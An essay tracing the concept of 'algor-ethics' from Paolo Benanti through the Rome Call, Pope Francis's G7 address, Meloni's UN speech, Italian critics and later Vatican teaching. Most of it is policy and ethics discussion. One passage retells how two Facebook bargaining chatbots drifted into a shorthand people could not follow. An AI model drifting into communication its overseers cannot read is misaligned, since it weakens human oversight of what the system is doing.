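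Benanti had already distinguished innovation from development in the SIR interview, as the first step in an argument that ended with tables of values for machines. In 2021, algor-ethics consists entirely of that distinction, and he no longer includes the tables. They would have been awkward to present alongside Mohamed's argument, because anyone persuaded by it would want to know who was going to write the tables.

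The tables' basic idea reappeared on 10 January 2023, when Jewish and Muslim representatives signed the Rome Call at the Vatican. There were three different accounts of algor-ethics that day. The organisers' press release, in Exaudi's *AI Ethics*, called it "an ethical development of artificial intelligence". Francis told the participants that it was "ethical reflection on the use of algorithms", in the English text in L'Osservatore Romano's *The life and future of a human being must not be left* (2023). FAO's *AI Ethics* quotes a speaker, almost certainly Benanti, on the need for a language that turns moral values into "something computable for the machine".

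The Pope's version is the loosest of these. He wanted such reflection in technical work as well as public debate, but people would still do the reflecting. Using asylum as his example, Francis (2023) said in *Discorso del Santo Padre Francesco ai partecipanti all'incontro "Rome Call"* that it was unacceptable to entrust a decision about a human being's life and future to an algorithm. This objection is about who decides, so better values inside the algorithm would not meet it, and a machine that defers to people would meet it only if it deferred every time.

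In his lecture that day, Benanti went well beyond the document he was there to promote. He argued that an engineers' ethic, which sets standards and makes production transparent, is not enough, because careful design does not make a weapon less dangerous. He compared technology to a car. People can know that the brakes work, and even how the maker built them, without knowing how to drive. The larger question is where they want to go. He thought the accumulated wisdom of religious traditions could help people decide, without giving them ready-made answers.

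This is a fair criticism of lists of principles, including the Call's own, because a system can be transparent and reliable and still serve a bad end. It is less clear how algor-ethics would help, since Benanti described it as a guardrail that keeps a car on the road, and a guardrail works the same way wherever the car is going.

In the Notre Dame seminar, Benanti connects the question of purpose with power. (The seminar probably dates from early 2024, because he mentions that the tennis player Jannik Sinner has just won the Australian Open.) He takes his main example from a 1980 essay by Langdon Winner, an American political theorist. Robert Moses, who built much of modern New York's infrastructure, had bridges built over a parkway to Jones Beach, and they were too low for buses. People without cars, who were more often poor or black, could not easily get to the beach. Benanti acknowledges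 that scholars dispute whether Moses intended this. He concludes from the story that every technological object imposes an order and shifts power from some people to others, and that ethics should therefore examine that shift instead of asking only whether a new technology is better or worse than the old one.

A low bridge excludes people without a guard, much as the form that won't accept a blank field controls an employee. On this view, a program already contains somebody's decisions about how people may live, and algor-ethics would be the attempt to make those decisions openly. That may be why Benanti returned to his old idea at the end of a lecture on power, saying that people must write the new chapter of ethics but that it "has to be executed by the machine". In an undated podcast with the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab, he also said that a machine that grants or refuses bank loans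 must understand ethical values, and that the moral law must become "computable".

Benanti left this out when *La Croix International* interviewed him in June 2024 (Besmond de Senneville and Le Priol, 2024). Asked whether the definition of algor-ethics differed from that of the ethics of technology, he said no. He described it as the ethics of technology applied to algorithms, which studies how they shape and transfer power, and gave the example of the algorithm that assigned Covid vaccination appointments in Italy. The interviewers had just suggested that not everyone defined the word as he would like. Benanti, who by then had more than one definition himself, replied that he had been the first to use the word and that his definition held for everyone, since people who call sex addiction "love" do not change what love means.

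### The G7 address of June 2024

Francis used the word again in *Intelligenza artificiale e pace* (Francis, 2023), his message for the World Day of Peace, published in December 2023. He described algor-ethics as an ethical development of algorithms in which values direct the course of new technologies. On 14 June 2024, in Apulia, he took the word to heads of government when he became the first pope to address a summit of the G7, a group of seven large democracies. Italy hosted the summit, and its government had been promoting the Rome Call and seeking new signatories, according to the policy analyst Gregory Allen in the article carried by OPB.

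The Holy See Press Office (2024) released both the speech Francis delivered and the full text he had prepared. In the full text, published in English in *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), Francis welcomes the Call's support for the "ethical moderation of algorithms and artificial intelligence programs" that he calls algor-ethics. "Moderation" may mean restraint in general or something like the work of website moderators. In either sense, people moderate the machines, whereas Benanti first wanted machines to take account of values.

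Francis then says that people and cultures rank values differently, and that a single ranking for the whole world seems hard to find. But he thinks they can find shared principles for dealing with dilemmas. He says the term "algor-ethics" condenses a series of such principles into a "global and pluralistic platform" that religions, international organisations and large companies can all support.

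This is a sensible way to get signatures, but it helps less with dilemmas, because the principles can conflict. Suppose a woman asks why the bank refused her a mortgage. The fullest answer might include the records of past borrowers whose defaults led the program to rate applicants like her as risky. Showing her those records would be transparent but would violate the borrowers' privacy. The bank has to rank the two principles, and Francis expects people to disagree about the ranking.

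Other parts of the address count against a computable ethics altogether. Francis says that AI can examine only what people have expressed in numbers and cannot propose general principles. He distinguishes a machine's technical choice among possibilities from a human decision, which takes practical wisdom. He concludes that people must keep control over what AI programs choose, and that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. These limits resemble a stricter form of Benanti's idea of deferral, although Francis doesn't connect them with the word algor-ethics.

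Much else in the speech resembles Benanti's work. Francis speaks of a "techno-human condition" and rejects the view that people make tools because of a deficiency. A note there cites Gehlen in the same Italian edition that Benanti uses. Francis also describes technology as "a form of order in social relations and an arrangement of power", the same conclusion Benanti drew from the bridges. Benanti was advising him on AI at the time. The day after the speech, Benanti (2024) published a commentary in the Italian Catholic newspaper *Avvenire*. He gave the techno-human condition a prominent place in it and did not claim any part in drafting the speech.

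Francis does not mention Benanti. In the Italian text of *Uno strumento affascinante e tremendo*, Francis (2024) writes of what "I have called" algor-ethics, and the note to the word cites only his own addresses of November 2019 and February 2020. The English translation of the November 2019 address omits the word.

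## How others have used and criticised the concept, 2020–2026

In April 2020, two months after the launch of the Rome Call, the moral theologian Giannino Piana asked whether algor-ethics was a new chapter of ethics. Piana was the doyen of Italy's moral theologians, according to his publisher, Interlinea (2023). In the Notre Dame seminar some years later, Benanti said that it was a new chapter. Piana also wrote a 2022 book on humanism in the digital age. Giordani (2022) reported in *La Stampa* that Piana thought the humanist tradition could still be of use, but only if people did more than reuse its contents, a condition that could reasonably apply to anyone who builds on algor-ethics too.

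### Mantini's five stages

In *Technological Sustainability and Artificial Intelligence Algor-ethics*, Alessandro Mantini (2022) applies the concept to AI development. He argues that monitoring an AI system requires examining every step between input and output, not just comparing the two. He therefore divides a project into five stages (data, model, learning, validation and reporting) and assigns an ethical attitude to each. The stages are based on a larger scheme in which love, expressed as service, keeps power and justice in order.

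The attitudes come from the Beatitudes, the blessings that open the Sermon on the Mount. (In Matthew's Gospel the blessed hunger and thirst for righteousness, and in Mantini's version for truth. The merciful don't get a stage, which a refused mortgage applicant might regret.)

The attitude for data is poverty of spirit. Mantini writes that any data set, however large, is poor compared with the reality it samples, and he suggests calling it "Poor Big Data". Engineers can apply this idea. The bank in the earlier examples could publish a list of what its records leave out, such as cash earnings or rent paid on time, and count the applicants affected by these gaps.

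He proposes meekness and "minority" for the model. The second term sounds Franciscan, since St Francis called his followers the lesser brothers. The model should stay smaller than reality and refer back to a human being who decides and evaluates. This is close to Benanti's idea of a machine that asks. The bank could test whether the person really decides. If an employee reviews 1,000 refusals recommended by the program and overturns none, either the program is excellent or the review is a formality. The bank could then slip in 20 files with deliberate mistakes, and it would know the review is a formality if the employee approved 18 of them.

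Learning calls for hunger and thirst for the truth. Mantini points out that the numbers a system learns always contain some error, partly from the data and partly from the model. One kind of error in the mortgage program is particularly hard to correct. Suppose the program predicts that 20% of applicants scoring between 570 and 599 would default. The bank refuses everyone below 600, so it never finds out whether the prediction is right. A bank hungry for the truth could lend to 200 of these applicants, chosen at random. If the prediction is right, about 40 will default, and the bank will have paid to confirm it. If only 16 default, chance can hardly explain the gap, and the cut-off is probably too high.

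Validation is harder. Mantini calls it "pacification", a peace between the designers' expectations, the quality of the data and the model, the size of the errors and the users' satisfaction. But people can make peace on many different terms, and Mantini gives the bank no more help than the Rome Call did in choosing how to treat its two districts. He also thinks human evaluation draws on a whole experience that nobody can codify, and if he is right about that, Benanti's translation of values into machine language breaks down at just this point. (He wants people to stop saying "artificial intelligence" and say "artificial processing" instead. Of everything in the article this would be the easiest to check, and probably matters least.)

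The last attitude, purity of heart, applies to the interface. Users should be able to see the person behind the machine. The bank could test this by asking refused applicants whether they know that a program scored them and whom they can complain to. But it could pass that test even with bad motives, and no inspector can certify that its motives are pure.

The data, the model and the learning stage all suggest real checks, but an engineer has to work out every one of them and could have done so without the Beatitudes. Mantini offers something closer to a reason for making the checks. He admits that his approach is difficult to apply because it requires a change of mentality, and that people working with large quantities at high speed may forget it for lack of time. That seems right, and it is a good argument for putting the checks in a procedure that doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind.

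### A word without its author

By 2026 some Italian writers were using the word *algoretica* without referring to Benanti. In *Quanto è umana l'intelligenza artificiale*, Paparella and Mancarella (2026) present it as the answer to what they call the fragility of algorithms, meaning that a program can be logically flawless and still do damage in a society it represents badly. Their bibliography doesn't include Benanti, and for the working method (check, revise, evaluate) they cite Mancarella's own textbook on Python programming for the life sciences.

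Paparella and Mancarella give some concrete design advice. They say that screens should neither hide information nor look so smooth that the data seem simpler than they are, and that a design should make an action possible without pushing the user into it. They also retell the story of two Facebook chatbots that researchers set to bargain over books, hats and balls. The bots drifted into a shorthand that people couldn't follow, because nobody had penalised departures from English. Paparella and Mancarella see this only as the result of a constraint nobody had thought to add, though newspapers treated it as a sign of machine intelligence.

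The chatbots in Paparella and Mancarella's article support Benanti's first idea better than its closing section on *algoretica*, which consists of three paragraphs of general principles. If a system will do whatever its designers forget to forbid, somebody has to express the norm in terms the system responds to. Paparella and Mancarella don't draw that conclusion. In their account, *algoretica* guides designers, and the article's English keyword for it is "algorithmics", an existing word for the study of algorithms.

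### Meloni's speech and the Italian commission

The word's largest political audience before the G7 summit was the United Nations General Assembly, where Meloni spoke on 20 September 2023. She said that earlier technological progress had improved human abilities but that AI threatened to replace them. She didn't want AI to become a zone without rules, and called for "global governance mechanisms" to make sure it respected ethical limits. She then asked for algor-ethics to be put into practice, explaining the term as "giving ethics to algorithms".

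An article on the Rome Call for AI Ethics website described Meloni's speech as a welcome sign of growing interest in the Call's aims. It defined algor-ethics as the need to study the ethical, social, political and economic effects of information technology. Meloni had asked for something other than study, but the article gives both definitions a few lines apart without comment.

In a 2024 thread on the Nexa mailing list, *padre Benanti sostituisce Amato alla commissione algoritmi*, the computer scientist Giuseppe Attardi thought that Meloni had got it wrong. He said that Benanti himself writes that giving ethics to algorithms is impossible, and accused him of trading on the term "algor-ethics". When Attardi told Benanti that people were misunderstanding his views, Benanti threw up his hands and said he would have to write another book.

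Meloni may not have misunderstood. "Giving ethics to algorithms" can mean putting values into a form that programs can use, which is a fair summary of what Benanti told SIR in 2019 and was still saying in the Notre Dame seminar at about the time of Attardi's message. It can also mean turning algorithms into moral agents, which he has always rejected. A politician could hardly have separated the two meanings in one sentence, but Benanti could have separated them in his own explanations and mostly didn't.

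The thread began with Benanti's appointment in January 2024 as chair of the Italian government's commission on AI and information, which dealt with the effects of AI on journalism and publishing. He replaced Giuliano Amato, a former prime minister, who had resigned after Meloni said publicly that choosing Amato had not been her idea. One list member posted a newspaper passage in which a journalist noted that Benanti already sat on a separate committee of AI experts under another member of the government. The journalist wondered whether the two bodies would say the same thing, making one redundant, or whether Benanti would become the servant of two masters, as in Goldoni's comedy.

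Attardi expected little from either. He wrote that every government sets up its own AI commissions and then ignores their recommendations. He remembered one exception from his own experience, a national doctorate in AI, for which a minister released 20 million euros a week before resigning. It has since paid for about 200 scholarships a year. Benanti still has his standing in publishing. Italpress' *Il 9 novembre il Premio De Sanctis, lectio magistralis di Padre Benanti* (2026) announced him as the main lecturer at the first edition of a prize for publishing, information, creativity and AI.

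Italy passed a general law on AI in September 2025, two years after the speech. The law describes its aim as "anthropocentric", and two of its provisions come close to Benanti's idea of deferral. In medicine, AI may support diagnosis and the choice of treatment, but the decision always belongs to the doctor. In the courts, only a judge may interpret the law, weigh the evidence and give the ruling. Under Benanti's idea, a machine defers to a person when it is uncertain, whereas these rules apply however certain it is. They are also duties on doctors and judges, so nobody has to translate them for a machine.

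### Whether ethics crowds out economics

The sharpest political criticism came from Andrea Capocci in the left-wing newspaper *il manifesto*, in a passage that the philosopher Daniela Tafani posted to the same thread. Capocci quoted Benanti's call for a way to make judgements of good and evil computable, and drily called it a vast programme. Capocci's main objection was that such a programme leaves out the economic power on which the big platforms' business rests. Capocci argued that dealing with that power would take changes in taxation, privacy and labour law. Talk of ethics diverts attention from this, on Capocci's account, and so doesn't bother the technology companies, with which Meloni wasn't looking for a fight.

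The argument can hold even if Benanti is sincere and right about ethics. It needs only that ministers and newspapers have limited attention, and that executives would rather discuss good and evil with a friar than deal with a tax inspector. Meloni's choice of Benanti as chair fits the argument quite well.

There is less evidence that ethics displaced anything. Italy had taxed the digital revenues of large companies since 2020, and its privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline for about a month in the spring of 2023. Algor-ethics was in circulation the whole time and prevented neither measure. Benanti had also been writing about the hidden labourers behind AI systems since 2021. Capocci's charge is fairest against the computable version of algor-ethics, because a table of values for the mortgage program would not change the bank, its market share or its tax bill.

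Four days before Capocci's article, *Il Secolo XIX* published an interview, probably with Benanti, that defends ethics against this kind of criticism. The political philosopher Maria Chiara Pievatolo quoted it on the list. The interviewee cites Lord Moulton, an English judge, for the view that ethics covers whatever the law cannot enforce. The example given is the sinking of the *Titanic*, when somebody said "women and children first" and people obeyed. The interviewee says society now needs a similar new layer of civilisation as an ethical cushion for AI.

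Pievatolo found the comparison rather disturbing and explained why in a separate post. One reason to share this unease is that the custom decided who would die in a shortage that the law could have prevented. The *Titanic* had lifeboat places for only about half of the roughly 2,200 people on board, and British rules at the time required even fewer. Two years after the sinking, an international convention required a place for everyone.

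The custom of saving women and children first also doesn't seem to work on its own. In 2012 the economists Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson compared 18 shipwrecks and found that women generally survived at a much lower rate than men. The *Titanic* was an exception, and there the captain gave the order and officers enforced it. The interviewee is right that no law covers everything, but anyone who wants an ethical cushion for AI should probably first ask what safeguards companies are required to have.

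### Ethics washing and the Rome Call

Critics brought a related charge of ethics washing against the Rome Call within days of its launch. Ethics washing means using talk of ethics to look responsible while avoiding binding rules. Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020) set the Call beside a 2019 warning by the journalist Karen Hao, about AI guidelines in general, that superficial promises were replacing genuine action. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, told Axios that "specificity is critical". The institute wanted companies to open their technology to outside researchers and to protect whistleblowers.

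The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) made the case at more length. The signatories encouraged new regulation but proposed no mechanism for it, and they put no limits on risky technologies such as facial recognition. The article argued that companies can happily accept that sort of regulation because they expect to shape it. As an example of how little outsiders can check, it cited Microsoft, which said that its ethics committee's advice had cost it significant sales but didn't say which technologies it had declined to sell.

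In Zona-M's *Vatican calls for ethics* (2020), Marco Fioretti, a Catholic writer on technology, asked why the Call seemed to be only for corporations. In *Algorethics?* (2023), published there after the Jewish and Muslim signing, he wrote that he liked Benanti's word and thought the alliance of religions excellent news. He proposed replacing "algorithm" with "automatic procedures", because he thought journalists used "algorithm" as if it were a conspiracy. He wrote that IBM and Microsoft had to take part, even against their will, but that with the companies in the front row and the rest of society missing, the dialogue reminded him of two wolves and a lamb voting on lunch. He offered the help of a group of Catholics, himself included, who had been arguing for free software since 2005.

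The companies have replied by stressing trust and modesty. According to Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2020), John Kelly of IBM said at the signing that people would trust AI more once they saw companies basing it on ethics and addressing questions of responsibility. This doesn't answer the critics, who worry about more trust without more checking. Dario Gil, IBM's director of research, gave a better reply at the Vatican in January 2023. USCCB's *North Star* reports him saying that there was no "grand solution", only a combination of answers, and that the industry needed all the help it could get. His example of a technology that can do good or harm was computer vision, which finds tumours but can also be used for harmful facial recognition, a use on which the Call had set no limit.

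Benanti's reply is the most candid. An unofficial website about the Pontifical Academy for Life's Call quotes him, without a date, as saying that the Call is "not about evaluation or compliance". He presents it as an offer of value that anyone may take up freely. This answers the complaint that the Call fails as regulation, since nobody meant it as regulation. It also gives up the independent certification that Benanti once wanted, which would ordinarily count as evaluation and compliance.

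The Call is voluntary, but its sponsors could still have included specific promises in it. In June 2020, less than four months after signing it, IBM told the US Congress that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to American police until a federal law governed its use. Both were responding to the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Each promise fits in one sentence, and a journalist can check whether the company has broken it.

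### The Vatican and Benanti in 2025 and 2026

The Vatican's teaching on AI has meanwhile become longer and more demanding. In January 2025, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova* ("Ancient and New"), a 117-paragraph note on artificial and human intelligence that covers work, schools, medicine and war. *Antiqua et nova* holds that AI should complement human intelligence and never replace it, and that machines, unlike human beings, are not moral agents. It calls for people to evaluate each application's purpose, the means it uses and the vision of humanity built into it. This is much the same as the "shared review" that Francis called algor-ethics in 2020, but the note does not support the idea of a moral language for machines.

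Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") followed in May 2026. Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The date suits an encyclical that defends the value of human work, urges governments to regulate AI, and condemns weapons that reduce human control over killing. Anyone who shares Capocci's worry will find more to like here than in the Rome Call, since labour and law are prominent again. Fioretti's worry is harder to dismiss, because Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the presentation, though this time alongside cardinals and theologians, and nobody asked the company to sign anything.

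Leo also writes that technology is never neutral, which was Benanti's starting premise. Not everyone involved in the Rome Call seems to hold it firmly. Archbishop Paglia, the Academy's president emeritus, said in Sky TG24's *Monsignor Paglia* (2026) in August that AI "remains a tool" and that the real problem is how people use it. If so, there would be little reason to put ethics into the design, as the Call that Paglia signed requires. The low bridges on the road to the beach, for example, kept buses out without anybody misusing them. Perhaps Paglia only meant that people, not machines, are to blame, which Leo would accept.

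In 2026 Benanti has written mostly about the people who own the technology. In March he published an essay in the journal *Le Grand Continent* whose title asks whether one must burn Peter Thiel, the American investor who co-founded Palantir. Yuin Labs' *Termites* traces the title to Simone de Beauvoir's essay on the Marquis de Sade, and to a French habit of using the formula for a serious examination of a dangerous thinker. According to a review reproduced by the publisher, Laterza, in his book on computational power, *La nuova logica del dominio*, data are the currency and algorithms become the legislators. The reviewer recommends the book to people who have read the encyclical.

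Kathpress' *KI-Berater des Papstes* summarised an interview Benanti gave to the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* in September. He said he wanted neither to condemn AI nor to idolise it, and that the question for him was "How much is too much?" Everyone is part of the game, he said, but most people have no say in its rules. He gave the example of a mobile phone that sells for 1,000 to 1,500 euros. The buyer owns the aluminium and glass but only licenses the software, so the company that sold the phone can still dictate how its owner uses it.

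Putting a table of values inside the phone would not change this, because the company would write the table and could rewrite it with the next update. Referring doubtful cases to a person would have the same weakness if that person worked for the company. The owner needs rights against the company, such as a right to install other software or to have the phone repaired elsewhere. Those rights are matters for consumer and competition law, which is roughly what Capocci had wanted to discuss in 2024.
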